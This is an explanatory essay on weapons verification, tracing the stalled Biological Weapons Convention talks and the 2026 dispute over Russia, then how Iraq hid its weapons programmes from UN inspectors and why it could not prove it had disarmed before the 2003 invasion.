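The convention still has no routine inspections, and the working group has moved slowly. A draft from its December 2025 session proposed another group devoted to compliance and verification. CBW Events (2026) reported "modest progress" at the February 2026 session. Delegates spent much of the August session revising the draft report in small groups, but they formally adopted only a brief account of the proceedings, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group has until the end of December 2026 to finish.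 When it met again on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI could greatly increase the threat from biological weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026).

### The dispute over Russia in 2026

The question left open by the trilateral visits is still disputed. In its annual compliance reports from 2021 to 2024, the US State Department assessed that Russia had an offensive biological weapons programme and was violating the convention. Russia denies this and makes its own accusations. In June 2026 General Alexei Rtishchev, who commands Russia's chemical and biological defence troops, said that documents released by American intelligence proved that Ukraine had broken the convention, according to Feshchuk of the Russian state outlet Vesti. Even if Ukraine had done so, that would not show that Russia was complying.

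A death in Siberia that autumn showed how little other governments can find out. A worker at the anti-plague institute in Irkutsk died of pneumonia, and Russian authorities initially monitored nearly 200 of her contacts. Russia denied that a laboratory accident had occurred, and the World Health Organization was asking what had killed her (Young, *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague*, 2026). The United States warned Moscow that withholding the details was contrary to Russia's international health obligations (Political Wire, *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death*, 2026), and the State Department formally requested more information.

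These reports do not show a violation of the convention. Anti-plague institutes handle dangerous bacteria for public health, and a worker could catch a fatal infection during legal research. The Soviet programme's use of some of these institutes is a reason to ask questions, but it does not show what this one was doing. American officials could request an explanation but had no right to visit the laboratory, much as in 1980, when they asked Moscow about Sverdlovsk.

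## How Iraq hid its weapons programmes and how inspectors found them, 1991–1995

The Biological Weapons Convention gives its members no right to inspect one another's laboratories. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had that right and almost every other power they had asked for, but the Iraqi government still hid much of its weapons work from them for four years. Before the war, it had built a large secret nuclear programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared nuclear material.

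### What nuclear safeguards missed before 1991

Iraq joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted IAEA safeguards. The material it declared included highly enriched uranium that France had supplied as research reactor fuel but that was also suitable for bombs. Inspectors could account for this fuel, but Iraq was also building undeclared plants to enrich its own uranium.

After defecting in 1995, General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, told UN officials that the French uranium was under safeguards and that Iraq "also tried to make their own", according to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* on the interview. The main centre for developing gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, was at Rashdiyah, on a site that had belonged to the agriculture ministry. Even after Iraq admitted the centrifuge project, it told the IAEA that the work had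 taken place at Tuwaitha, its declared nuclear research centre. Kamel said that this was meant "to divert attention".

The safeguarded uranium was also at risk. Iraqi officials told the IAEA that after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 the government had ordered a crash project to use it in a bomb. Kamel denied this, but said that Iraq had already decided to use the French uranium and that the centrifuges were not ready. If Iraq had taken the fuel, inspectors would have noticed at their next visit, which might have been too late.

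The IAEA found the hidden programme only after Iraq had lost the war and had to admit inspectors with much greater powers. According to Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, American analysts had images of large saucer-shaped objects in Iraq but could not tell what they were. In June 1991 a human source gave an IAEA team information that helped to identify them as magnets from calutrons, machines that enrich uranium by a method most experts had nearly forgotten. As with the satellite pictures of Sverdlovsk, analysts needed a human source to make sense of the images. Iraq claimed that its main plant, at Tarmiya, was for testing high-voltage transformers, and that the first calutrons inspectors saw were ordinary scientific instruments.

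The inspectors traced some of the equipment to a military facility west of Baghdad. Iraqi officials blocked their access, but on 28 June the team photographed equipment that Iraq had not declared. Two days later the government formed a high-level committee under Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz, and on 7 July Iraq declared a nuclear programme. These dates come from *Iraq Concealment* (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2008), the text of a briefing by the UN inspectors.

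In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which states can sign in addition to their ordinary safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples to check for traces of undeclared work. They can also ask to take samples at other locations.

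Under these rules, inspectors could have entered the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. Tarmiya would have been harder, because the IAEA would have needed a reason to ask about a plant that supposedly tested transformers. The protocol is also voluntary, so a government with a secret programme can decline to sign it, although refusing may make other governments suspicious.

### The powers of the UN commission

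Security Council resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and the plants that made them. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to see that this happened. The IAEA handled nuclear weapons with UNSCOM's help.

According to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), the Security Council's system required Iraq to disclose everything and UNSCOM to verify the disclosure before the banned items were destroyed, removed or made harmless under international supervision. The order was important because it let inspectors count the weapons before watching their destruction. It also made Iraq, which knew what it had, responsible for the first step.

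UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in 1999, lists the inspectors' rights in its *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). They could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, including sites Iraq had not declared. They could copy records, interview staff, photograph anything, take samples out of the country and fly their own aircraft overhead. No state is likely to grant such powers in an ordinary treaty negotiation. Iraq at first rejected them as an infringement of its sovereignty, but accepted them on 14 May 1991 after heavy pressure from the Security Council, including an implied threat of renewed military action.

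Iraq also had an economic reason to cooperate. The export ban, which cut off its oil income, would remain until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. But UNSCOM had to work out its methods as it went along, because no international body had inspected a country for biological weapons or missiles before. For the first few months, the inspectors flew in on a leased Romanian aircraft that Tucker calls "barely airworthy".

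### False declarations and hidden records

Iraq's first declarations, in April 1991, understated its missiles and chemical weapons and denied that it had any biological weapons. A document dated 4 April 1991, the day after the Council passed the resolution, suggests that the deception began early. The document, which inspectors obtained four years later, contains a high-level committee's instructions to staff at Al Atheer, a plant for designing and making nuclear weapons, on how to hide the plant's purpose.

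Tucker calls the pattern that followed "cheat and retreat". When inspectors proved that Iraq had left something undeclared, Iraq admitted that part and presented the new account as complete. It tried to judge how much the inspectors knew and adjusted its declarations to match, so over time they came to resemble Western intelligence assessments. Agreement between the two was therefore weak evidence that either was accurate, since Iraq might only have worked out what analysts already believed.

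Some false declarations gave inspectors useful leads. Iraq said only ten scientists had worked on biological warfare, all on defensive research. The inspectors noticed that the account included senior officials and technical staff but no middle managers, and concluded that Iraq was withholding names. They eventually found that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part.

Records would have settled many of these disputes. Iraqi officials later admitted that in the summer of 1991 a "high authority" told the directors of weapons sites to pack up their important documents. Staff from the special security organisations then collected them, apparently without written orders or receipts. Before this admission, Iraq had maintained that it ordered the destruction of all documents on the banned programmes in 1991, a claim that UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of 11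 October called "patently false".

### The secret destruction of July 1991

After the inspectors photographed the nuclear equipment, Iraqi leaders seem to have decided they could no longer safely keep everything. In July 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed large quantities of missiles, chemical and biological weapons and related equipment. The destruction violated resolution 687, which required international supervision, and Iraq did not tell UNSCOM about it until March 1992.

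Much of the destruction was real, but Iraq also used it to hide other missile work. It declared that it had destroyed 89 long-range missiles, but the true number was 83. UNSCOM had to match the missiles Iraq had acquired against those it had fired, tested or destroyed. Iraq listed the extra six as destroyed so that inspectors would not ask what else had happened to them, because it wanted to hide some tests and its efforts to build its own missiles.

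Iraq kept some of the equipment it was supposedly destroying. An officer of the Special Republican Guard hid tools and parts for making missile engines at his villa near Baghdad from July 1991 until March 1992, when his unit moved them elsewhere. Iraq said they had come from a destruction site at Al Alam, north of Tikrit, and that it had sent about ten truckloads of material there. UNSCOM found that more than 100 vehicles had been at the site in early July and had left by the time any destruction began on 22 July. This showed that Iraq's account of the event was unreliable, but not that Iraq had kept a hundred truckloads of weapons material, because what the vehicles carried was unknown.

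The inspectors also mistook biological bombs for chemical ones. In October 1991 they supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs that Iraq had presented as chemical weapons. Some had black stripes and an unusual inner coating because Iraq had made them for biological agents. In 1992 inspectors examined fragments of other biological bombs, again believed them to be chemical, and took no samples. They saw no reason to test for biological agents because they believed Iraq had never put such agents into weapons.

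### Civilian cover at Al Hakam

Iraq's main plant for producing biological agents was Al Hakam, in the desert south-west of Baghdad. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* explains that foreign companies had helped to build Iraq's main chemical weapons complex, and their presence had exposed its purpose. Iraq therefore built Al Hakam in 1988 without foreign contractors and ordered equipment in the names of other organisations. The American-led coalition did not know what the plant was and did not bomb it in the 1991 war, although it bombed a baby-milk factory that it suspected of making biological weapons.

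In May 1991 Iraq declared Al Hakam a civilian plant intended to make products such as vaccines and animal feed. Before the first biological weapons inspectors arrived, staff at the weapons sites removed records, rearranged equipment, decontaminated the buildings and prepared cover stories. The inspectors reached Al Hakam in September, took samples and found no trace of biological agents. After the clean-up, negative samples were likely whether or not the plant was civilian, so they were weak evidence that it was.

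The inspectors found the site odd because it had air defences around it and bunker-like buildings set far apart, and the business case for making animal feed there was weak. But they assumed that a plant with such poor protection against leaks could not handle dangerous microbes. They made one limited visit in 1992 and another in 1993, and regular monitoring began only in 1994.

A foreign company built the Al Dawrah factory to make animal vaccines, and Iraq took it over for weapons work in 1990. Inspectors who visited between 1991 and 1995 recognised that it could make biological agents, but judged it legitimate because they saw no changes to the original design. Iraq had needed few changes to use it for weapons work. The Biological Weapons Convention's negotiators had left this problem with dual-use equipment unsolved, and the right to enter the building did not solve it.

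Foreign intelligence helped inspectors less with the biological programme than it had with the calutrons. Governments referred a number of suspect sites to UNSCOM, but none of those that inspectors visited proved to have belonged to the programme. The governments did not name Al Hakam or Al Dawrah. Inspectors knew about both because Iraq had declared them, giving their correct locations but false purposes.

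### The growth-media balance

Growing bacteria requires growth media, nutrient mixtures that hospitals use in small amounts to identify infections. In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it had learned about Iraq's biological work and, according to FAS, tried to draw up a material balance for the equipment and growth media Iraq had acquired. Inspectors could then compare the amount that had entered Iraq with the amount that remained, without having to establish what each building was for.

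UNSCOM (1995) reported the result to the Security Council that April. A government purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of media in 1988, and inspectors had found about 22 tonnes still in storage:

39 tonnes imported − 22 tonnes found = 17 tonnes missing

Iraq said the purchase was for hospitals, but by its own figures all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the full order would have lasted at least 195 years, and the missing part alone about 85. The manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years.

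Hospitals normally buy growth media in packs of a kilogram or less, because an opened pack deteriorates quickly, but these supplies had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Iraq attributed both the quantity and the drums to a single mistake. But the health ministry had kept placing its usual small orders, including some for media that the purchasing agency had just bought by the tonne. UNSCOM also had information that Iraq had bought more media in 1989 and 1990, which is hard to explain as one mistake.

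Iraq then had to say where the missing 17 tonnes of growth media had gone. It claimed that it had sent the media to provincial hospitals in 1989 and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. Hospitals in regions without riots had received none. Iraq had not sent replacements to the damaged hospitals either, although it still had 22 tonnes in store. It produced documents to support the story and later admitted that officials had "recreated" them.

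Published figures for the missing growth media differ. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* summarises a 2022 account by Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, a former UNSCOM inspector, according to which Iraq imported 42 tonnes and 20 tonnes were missing.

| Account | What the import figure covers | Imported (tonnes) | Found (tonnes) | Missing (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM, April 1995 | One agency's purchases in 1988 | About 39 | About 22 | About 17 |
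| UNSCOM, January 1999 | Iraq's later declaration for 1988 | Over 40 | 22 | No single total given |
| The Trench, on Kraatz-Wadsack's account | All imports before 1991 | 42 | 22 | 20 |

The amount found is the same in all three accounts, so the difference comes from the import figures. The 42-tonne figure covers a longer period and probably includes the later purchases that UNSCOM mentioned in 1995. It may also include orders that inspectors discovered afterwards, since UNSCOM reported in 1999 that Iraq had still left at least 600 kilograms out of its declaration. This explanation appears in none of the accounts, but it fits their dates and wording. The amount found is also somewhat uncertain, because some of the 22 tonnes probably came from outside the weapons programme. If so, more than 20 tonnes of the programme's own supplies were missing.

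Iraq's hospitals would have used at most 1.2 tonnes over the six years from 1989 to 1994, so hospital use could explain only a small part of the missing material, whether the total was 17 or 20 tonnes.

### Why supplier records mattered

A material balance is accurate only if its starting figure is, and Iraq had strong reasons to understate its imports. But the sellers were foreign companies with their own records, which Iraq could not alter or destroy. Tucker describes how UNSCOM's analysts compared information from these companies with what inspectors found in Iraq. In 1999 UNSCOM reported that Iraq had supplied no documents for the 1988 imports, but that UNSCOM could confirm the four largest orders itself.

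A supplier also told UNSCOM that Iraq had ordered a special air-filtration system for laboratories at Al Hakam. Iraq denied placing the order and said it had lost the relevant page of the building plans. UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of 20 June reported that governments had sent more documentary evidence since April, which strengthened the commission's suspicion that Iraq had made biological agents. Governments were less open with the public. In April 1995, a British minister declined to comment in detail on what UNSCOM had told the government about firms that traded with Iraq, according to Hansard (1995).

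This method relied on Iraq's dependence on imports. It would probably have worked less well against the Soviet Union, which had a large microbiological industry of its own and would have left fewer invoices abroad. Iraq also failed to get rid of the remaining 22 tonnes, which helped the inspectors by showing them what kind of drums it had bought.

The balance did not prove that Iraq had made weapons. Somebody could have stolen the media or thrown it away, and even if Iraq had grown bacteria, the missing tonnage could not show what Iraq had done with the bacteria. The Trench says that UNSCOM confronted Iraq with "irrefutable evidence" in early 1995, but in April the commission concluded only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used some of the material to produce biological agents. The case was strong because Iraq had failed to offer any innocent explanation that fitted the facts.

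### The admission of July 1995

By the spring of 1995 the biological programme was the main issue still in dispute, and Iraq tried to bargain with it. Aziz told UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, that Iraq would address the subject in late June if the inspectors first reported that the chemical and missile questions were closed. UNSCOM's June report was favourable but stopped just short of declaring them closed. Aziz judged this sufficient, and on 1 July Iraqi officials admitted for the first time that Iraq had run an offensive biological weapons programme and had produced agents at Al Hakam. They still denied putting any into weapons.

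UNMOVIC attributes this admission to pressure from inspectors who were investigating the growth media, among other things. The hope of ending sanctions clearly mattered too, since Iraq chose the date to suit its negotiations. That hope gave Iraq a reason to settle the question, and the missing media made it difficult to do so with another denial.

UNSCOM's experts suspected that Iraq had adjusted the production figures in its new account to explain the missing media. They advised Iraq not to submit the declaration, but Iraq did so on 4 August. Meanwhile, Saddam Hussein had threatened to end cooperation unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions, and his foreign minister had set a deadline of 31 August.

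### Hussein Kamel's defection and the chicken farm

Kamel, who was also Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, left Baghdad on 7 August and received asylum in Jordan. Within a week Iraq had dropped its deadline and invited Ekéus back. On 17 August officials withdrew the declaration they had submitted less than two weeks earlier. They admitted that Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents shortly before the Gulf War, and that more sites had been involved. They also disclosed that Iraq had made its own missile engines. In the following weeks, inspectors used newly obtained documents to make Iraq admit to a much larger programme for the nerve agent VX.

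On 20 August, as he prepared to leave, Ekéus complained in public that Iraq had not handed over a single document. Soon afterwards an Iraqi general asked him to stop on the way to the airfield at a farm that the general said had belonged to Kamel. The inspectors found boxes in a locked chicken house there. The boxes held papers, microfiches, videotapes and computer disks, with well over half a million pages in all. Most of the material concerned the nuclear programme.

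Iraqi officials said that Kamel had hidden all this without the knowledge of the country's leaders, a convenient explanation that blamed four years of deception on one traitor. The papers contradicted it, since they included the Al Atheer document, which contained instructions from a committee. UNSCOM also thought that somebody had selected the papers, because they included little on purchasing networks and nothing from the headquarters of the military industries or the defence ministry's archives.

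Ekéus interviewed Kamel on 22 August, after obtaining the boxes. Iraq had therefore made its main disclosures before Kamel told the inspectors anything, presumably because it expected him to talk. Kamel confirmed much of what Iraq had just admitted and named places and people. Asked whether the biological weapons and agents still existed, he replied that "nothing remained". He said Iraq had also destroyed its missiles but had kept blueprints and moulds for making new ones and had hidden two launchers.

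Kamel's denial that weapons still existed is somewhat more believable because a defector who wanted to seem valuable might have been expected to claim that they did. He had also directed the programmes and their concealment, so he was in a position to know. But he offered no records of the destruction, and UNSCOM had just learned how much Iraqi officials had lied about the same events.

### Four years of misplaced confidence

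In June 1995, UNSCOM told the Security Council that its accounting of Iraq's banned missiles was essentially complete and that it had a "good overall picture" of the chemical weapons programme. By October, it had no reliable count of the missiles and could not rule out that Iraq still had stocks of VX. In its 1999 report, UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it during the commission's first four years, both about past programmes and about banned work that continued under its monitoring. In 1993 and 1994, for example, Iraq secretly tried to copy missile-guidance equipment, using staff and facilities that UNSCOM was monitoring.

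By mid-1995 UNSCOM's inspectors had overseen the destruction of more than 28,000 chemical munitions and 480,000 litres of chemical agents, and they had got Iraq to admit to a biological weapons programme before Kamel defected. They made their worst errors where, by UNSCOM's own account, they had generally accepted Iraq's declarations at face value. They did better on the biological programme because they had come to distrust the declarations and had a figure for Iraq's imports from a source outside the country.

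Iraq destroyed the whole Al Hakam complex in 1996 under UN supervision. UNSCOM began to investigate Iraq's concealment and to ask for documents or physical remains to support each Iraqi claim. Iraq would find this evidence hard to provide for weapons it had blown up in secret.

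## Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed, 1995–2003

Until 1995 most governments underestimated the weapons programmes that Iraq was hiding, but by 2002 they were overestimating what it had. The major Western intelligence services believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, when it had secretly destroyed them in 1991. Iraq could not prove this, and its denials were hard to believe because earlier ones had been false.

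### From checking declarations to investigating concealment

After Hussein Kamel defected, Iraq revised its account. To check the new version, UNSCOM had laboratories test warhead fragments from the sites where Iraq had blown the warheads up. UNSCOM said it was never meant to do this kind of forensic work.

The commission's inquiry into the concealment led to the Special Security Organization, which Saddam had put in charge of the deception. The agency's main job was to prevent coups by spying on other spies and on ruling-party members, according to Helfont (2023) in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*. To learn where the agency had kept warheads in 1991, inspectors needed access to its staff and files, which could also reveal how Saddam protected himself.

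The disputes over access grew worse. Iraq delayed visits to five sites in March 1996 and turned inspectors away from others that summer, according to the chronology in the Arms Control Association's *Iraq*. In June 1997 Iraqi officials grabbed at the controls of UNSCOM helicopters in flight. That autumn Iraq closed what it called "presidential sites" to inspectors and ordered the Americans among them to leave.

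In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, negotiated special procedures for eight presidential sites, and inspectors visited them in March and April without incident. But Iraq had months beforehand to remove anything it wanted to hide, so the visits could show little about the past.

### Spying through the inspections

Iraq complained that UNSCOM cared more about gathering intelligence, perhaps for an attack, than about disarmament. The complaint had some basis. Helfont writes that American intelligence agencies worked with the inspections and had penetrated them. By the mid-1990s the United States wanted to remove Saddam and had attempted a coup.

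UNSCOM was vulnerable to this because governments lent it almost all its staff and paid their salaries. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a report by its successor, UNMOVIC, acknowledges a strong perception that UNSCOM was "under the influence of the US". UNMOVIC employed its own staff for this reason. But no inspection body could have managed entirely without governments, whose information about foreign suppliers had helped UNSCOM expose the biological programme.

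The spying also made Iraq's behaviour harder to interpret. When Saddam kept inspectors away from his security service, American analysts assumed he was hiding weapons. Helfont, citing a 2006 CIA review, argues that Saddam was trying to avoid a coup. A ruler with either motive would have kept inspectors out, so the refusals were poor evidence of weapons.

On 5 August 1998 Iraq suspended cooperation. It briefly relented in November, when American and British air strikes seemed imminent. UNSCOM and the IAEA withdrew their staff on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain began bombing, and Iraq then declared the inspections over. International inspectors did not return for almost four years, except for limited IAEA checks on declared nuclear sites.

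The inspectors' departure also left American intelligence poorly informed. Charles Duelfer, who had been UNSCOM's deputy chairman and later led the American search for Iraq's weapons, recalls in *Finding the Truth* that analysts had come to depend on the inspectors' data and had not built up their own sources.

### The weapons nobody could account for

In January 1999 UNSCOM sent the Security Council a list of the questions it considered most important. Several came from material balances that did not add up.

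| Item | Iraq's account | What UNSCOM could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells filled with mustard agent | Iraq lost 550 shortly after the Gulf War | No trace of them |
| R-400 aerial bombs | Iraq made 1,550 and secretly destroyed more than 1,000 | About 500 of those destroyed were in too poor a state to count |
| VX nerve agent | Iraq made 3.9 tonnes and never put any into weapons | Documents for 1988 but no verifiable evidence for 1990; traces on warhead fragments |
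| Chemical bombs used in the 1980s | Iraq's declarations gave a total | An Iraqi document put the total about 6,000 lower |
| Missile propellant | Iraq secretly destroyed over 500 tonnes | No documents to confirm the quantity |

Iraq argued that the 550 missing mustard shells no longer mattered because their contents would have decayed. But inspectors had found a dozen other shells at an old storage site, and when they took samples in April 1998, the mustard was still 94 to 97% pure. If the missing shells existed, an army could still have used them.

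The R-400 question might have been easier to settle. A full account of what happened to the bombs' parachute tail sections would have shown the largest number of bombs Iraq could have built. UNSCOM had asked for this information and Iraq supplied it, but inspectors had not yet checked it on the ground when their work ended.

The 6,000-bomb discrepancy was potentially the largest, because if Iraq had dropped fewer bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, it should have had more left in 1991. UNSCOM found the document containing the figures during an inspection in July 1998, but Iraqi officials took it from the chief inspector and refused to return it. UNSCOM said the figures undermined the starting point of its entire chemical weapons account.

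UNSCOM said it could not verify Iraq's statement that the missing weapons no longer existed, but it did not claim that any of them still did. It warned that many of its figures relied on Iraqi declarations it had not confirmed, and it considered the biological declarations too unreliable for any material balance. Inspectors had a much better account of the nuclear programme. The IAEA reported in February 1999 that it had no sign of meaningful amounts of weapon-usable material in Iraq. A UN panel concluded the following month that "the bulk" of the banned programmes was gone.

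In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that the country still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, because only Iraq had the essential information and the Security Council had required Iraq to disclose it. It was fair to require Iraq to produce the evidence, but its failure to do so did not make hidden weapons much more likely.

### Why the gaps proved little

A gap in the accounts is evidence of hidden weapons only if it is more likely when weapons exist than when they do not. Let p be the chance, before anyone looks at the accounts, that Iraq is hiding weapons. Let a be the chance of finding such gaps if it is, and b the chance of finding them if it has secretly destroyed everything. Once inspectors find gaps, the chance of hidden weapons is:

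a × p / (a × p + b × (1 − p))

Suppose hidden weapons would leave gaps 95% of the time and secret destruction would leave them 90% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but b must be high, because people who blow up weapons in a hurry and keep few records can rarely account for them all. If p is 50%, the result is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45), or about 51%, so the gaps hardly change the estimate.

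If Iraq had destroyed its weapons in front of inspectors who counted them first, gaps would have been much rarer. With b at 20%, finding gaps would raise the chance of hidden weapons from 50% to about 83%. By destroying the weapons in secret, Iraq lost its best means of showing that it had disarmed and deprived inspectors of a test they could have used to judge whether it had.

A long list of gaps is weaker evidence than it seems. Five independent gaps of this kind would raise a 50% probability that Iraq had kept weapons to about 57%. Most of Iraq's gaps arose from the same events in 1991, so together they would raise it less.

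Iraq also had reasons to withhold records of weapons it no longer had. UNSCOM had warned that any leftover missile propellant would suggest that Iraq had kept missiles, because nothing else used it. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly, 2025), the CIA learned after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had hidden its propellant records to conceal an old violation. The records would have revealed that Iraq made its own oxidiser, a propellant ingredient, before 1991.

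The laboratory results on VX were stronger evidence than the gaps. Iraq said that the warheads had never held a chemical agent, but chemists found the breakdown products of VX on the fragments, which would have been unlikely if Iraq were telling the truth. Physical evidence also contradicted Iraq's claim that it had destroyed 15 biological warheads at the same time, and UNSCOM inferred that Iraq had kept some of them beyond July 1991. These findings showed that Iraq was still lying about the past, but not what it had in 1998.

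### The cheater's dilemma

Iraq's government did not give a full account of its past weapons programmes, even though it had nothing left to hide. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that the sanctions would stay if Iraq's leaders kept denying these programmes, but that admitting more would prove their earlier declarations false, which would also make governments less willing to lift the sanctions.

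The ceasefire terms did not oblige the Security Council to lift the sanctions once Iraq had disarmed. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made the overthrow of Saddam official American policy. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, later said that lifting the sanctions had been "politically untenable for the American leadership".

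In a lecture at Oxford, also called *Cheaters Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) described how Saddam's ministers had argued over this dilemma in 1995. Tariq Aziz wanted to admit the biological programme and get the sanctions lifted. Kamel objected that Iraq had hidden its biological weapons within its chemical declarations, so an admission would reopen every file. That July, Iraq compromised between the two positions by stating, implausibly, that it had made biological agents but no weapons.

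As Kamel had predicted, when Iraq handed over its hidden papers after his defection, sceptical governments took them as proof that it was always hiding something. The CIA concluded in 2004 that the handover had been a genuine, if face-saving, attempt to disclose what Iraq had hidden, and that major concealment had ended in 1995. UNSCOM had good reason to doubt this at the time, since the papers were incomplete and Iraq was still protecting its security services.

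The leadership also had trouble getting officials to obey. In her lecture, Braut-Hegghammer said that ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to believe that the order to cooperate was real. Some officials hid documents, including centrifuge designs, in their gardens. Some hoped to profit from the documents, and others were waiting for the regime to fall. An inspector who found such a design would naturally have suspected the government. Several senior officials also did not believe Saddam when he told them that Iraq had no banned weapons.

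Even Iraq's attempts to avoid trouble caused suspicion. In early 2003 Iraqi officials told staff never to mention nerve gas in any communication, although Iraq had none. That February, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that intercepted orders to clean a site before inspectors arrived were evidence of a cover-up. According to Helfont, Iraqi records show that the officials feared residue from an old programme would cause a false alarm.

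Pauly accepts much of this account but thinks it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. In his view, the United States never credibly promised to end the punishment if Iraq fully complied. He quotes recordings of private meetings in which Saddam tells advisers that they can have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". These recordings are better evidence than what his officials later told their captors, because Saddam did not expect outsiders to hear them. Pauly concedes that his theory does not explain why Saddam readmitted inspectors in 2002, when relief was no more likely, but the obvious reason is the American threat to invade.

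A better-known explanation is that Saddam was bluffing to make Iran think he might still have the weapons. UN inspectors suggested something similar as early as 1992. The idea became popular after Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he had feared an Iranian invasion, and an Iraqi general spoke of "deterrence by doubt". The general later withdrew the claim, and Helfont reports that scholars have found no trace of such a strategy in millions of pages of Iraqi records. Saddam might not have written down such a sensitive plan. But Iraq had been telling the world for a decade that it had no such weapons, which doesn't fit well with a bluff.

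### How suspicion became certainty

In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq's obstruction "almost certainly" came more from a wish to keep its options open than from fear of revealing past offences. The judgment was reasonable at the time, because inspectors had just caught Iraq hiding nuclear equipment. Braut-Hegghammer found that nobody seriously reconsidered it as Iraq's behaviour changed.

Eleven years later, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them, and probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the war, a commission appointed by President George W. Bush called these conclusions "all wrong" in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its report. The agencies had been right about almost nothing except that Iraq's missiles exceeded the permitted range.

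The commission accepted that Iraq's history gave analysts reason to suspect it, but faulted them for treating a reasonable hypothesis as a presumption and then requiring proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. Some analysts treated contrary evidence as a sign of successful concealment. In terms of the formula, they let both a clean result and a suspicious one raise the probability that Iraq had weapons, which is logically inconsistent.

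Iraq's purchase of high-strength aluminium tubes is a clear example. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, although they matched the size and material of the tubes in ordinary rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story, but investigators after the war concluded that it was the best explanation.

Nearly all the information about mobile biological plants came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. CIA analysts trusted him partly because his story agreed with what they already believed. British analysts trusted Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 for a similar reason, and he was telling the truth. Agreement with an existing theory is therefore a weak test of a defector, particularly when nobody has checked whether he could have known what he reported. Doubts about Curveball arose before Powell's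 speech to the Security Council but never reached him.

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. This leaves open how much those judgments influenced the decision to invade. Pauly notes that Bush told an interviewer in April 2002, six months before the agencies' estimate, that he had made up his mind "that Saddam needs to go".

### The last inspections

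UNMOVIC began its inspections on 27 November 2002, after the Security Council had demanded a new declaration and access to every site. Iraq submitted thousands of pages on 7 December. Braut-Hegghammer found that officials had removed some historical details that Iraq had previously declared, because they feared these details would be read as a new violation. The omissions looked like more concealment to outsiders.

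UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (6 March 2003) grouped about 100 open questions into 29 clusters and suggested what Iraq could do about each. The Security Council had wanted precise tasks so that nobody could keep adding demands. Iraqi officials had also proposed ways to settle questions about Iraq's destruction of weapons in 1991. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, thought the proposals could have worked within months, though they would not have accounted for every item. The American-led invasion began later in March.

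UNMOVIC later concluded that "proving the negative is a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". It contrasted Iraq with South Africa and Libya, where inspections went smoothly after the governments admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors to verify their accounts. Because those governments had chosen to disclose, their experience offers limited guidance on a state that has already spent years lying.

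### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of about 1,600 people with British and Australian members, searched for the weapons from May 2003 to September 2004. It could study captured documents, visit any site and interview hundreds of Iraqis, including Saddam. It found no stockpiles and no credible sign that Iraq had made chemical weapons after 1991. Iraq had also not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme after that year.

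The group also concluded, in *Regime Strategic Intent*, that Saddam wanted to end the sanctions first and then recreate his weapons capability, mainly because of Iran. He believed that chemical weapons and missiles had saved his government in the 1980s. In the meantime, he tried to keep Iraq's weapons scientists in the country and employed.

The evidence for this plan is weaker than the evidence that the weapons were gone. The Iraq Survey Group found no written plan and relied heavily on what officials had heard or inferred. Many of the witnesses were prisoners who feared prosecution. Ja'far Diya' Ja'far, Saddam's former science adviser, expected all the programmes to resume after sanctions but said he had never heard Saddam say so explicitly. He thought the only preparation Iraq had made was to keep the scientists.

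Duelfer argues that analysts should not expect to find documents, because Saddam's subordinates survived by anticipating his wishes. This may well be true of a dictatorship, but analysts before the war also explained away missing evidence, so the argument needs care. The testimony of several officials is at least positive evidence, which the pre-war case often lacked.

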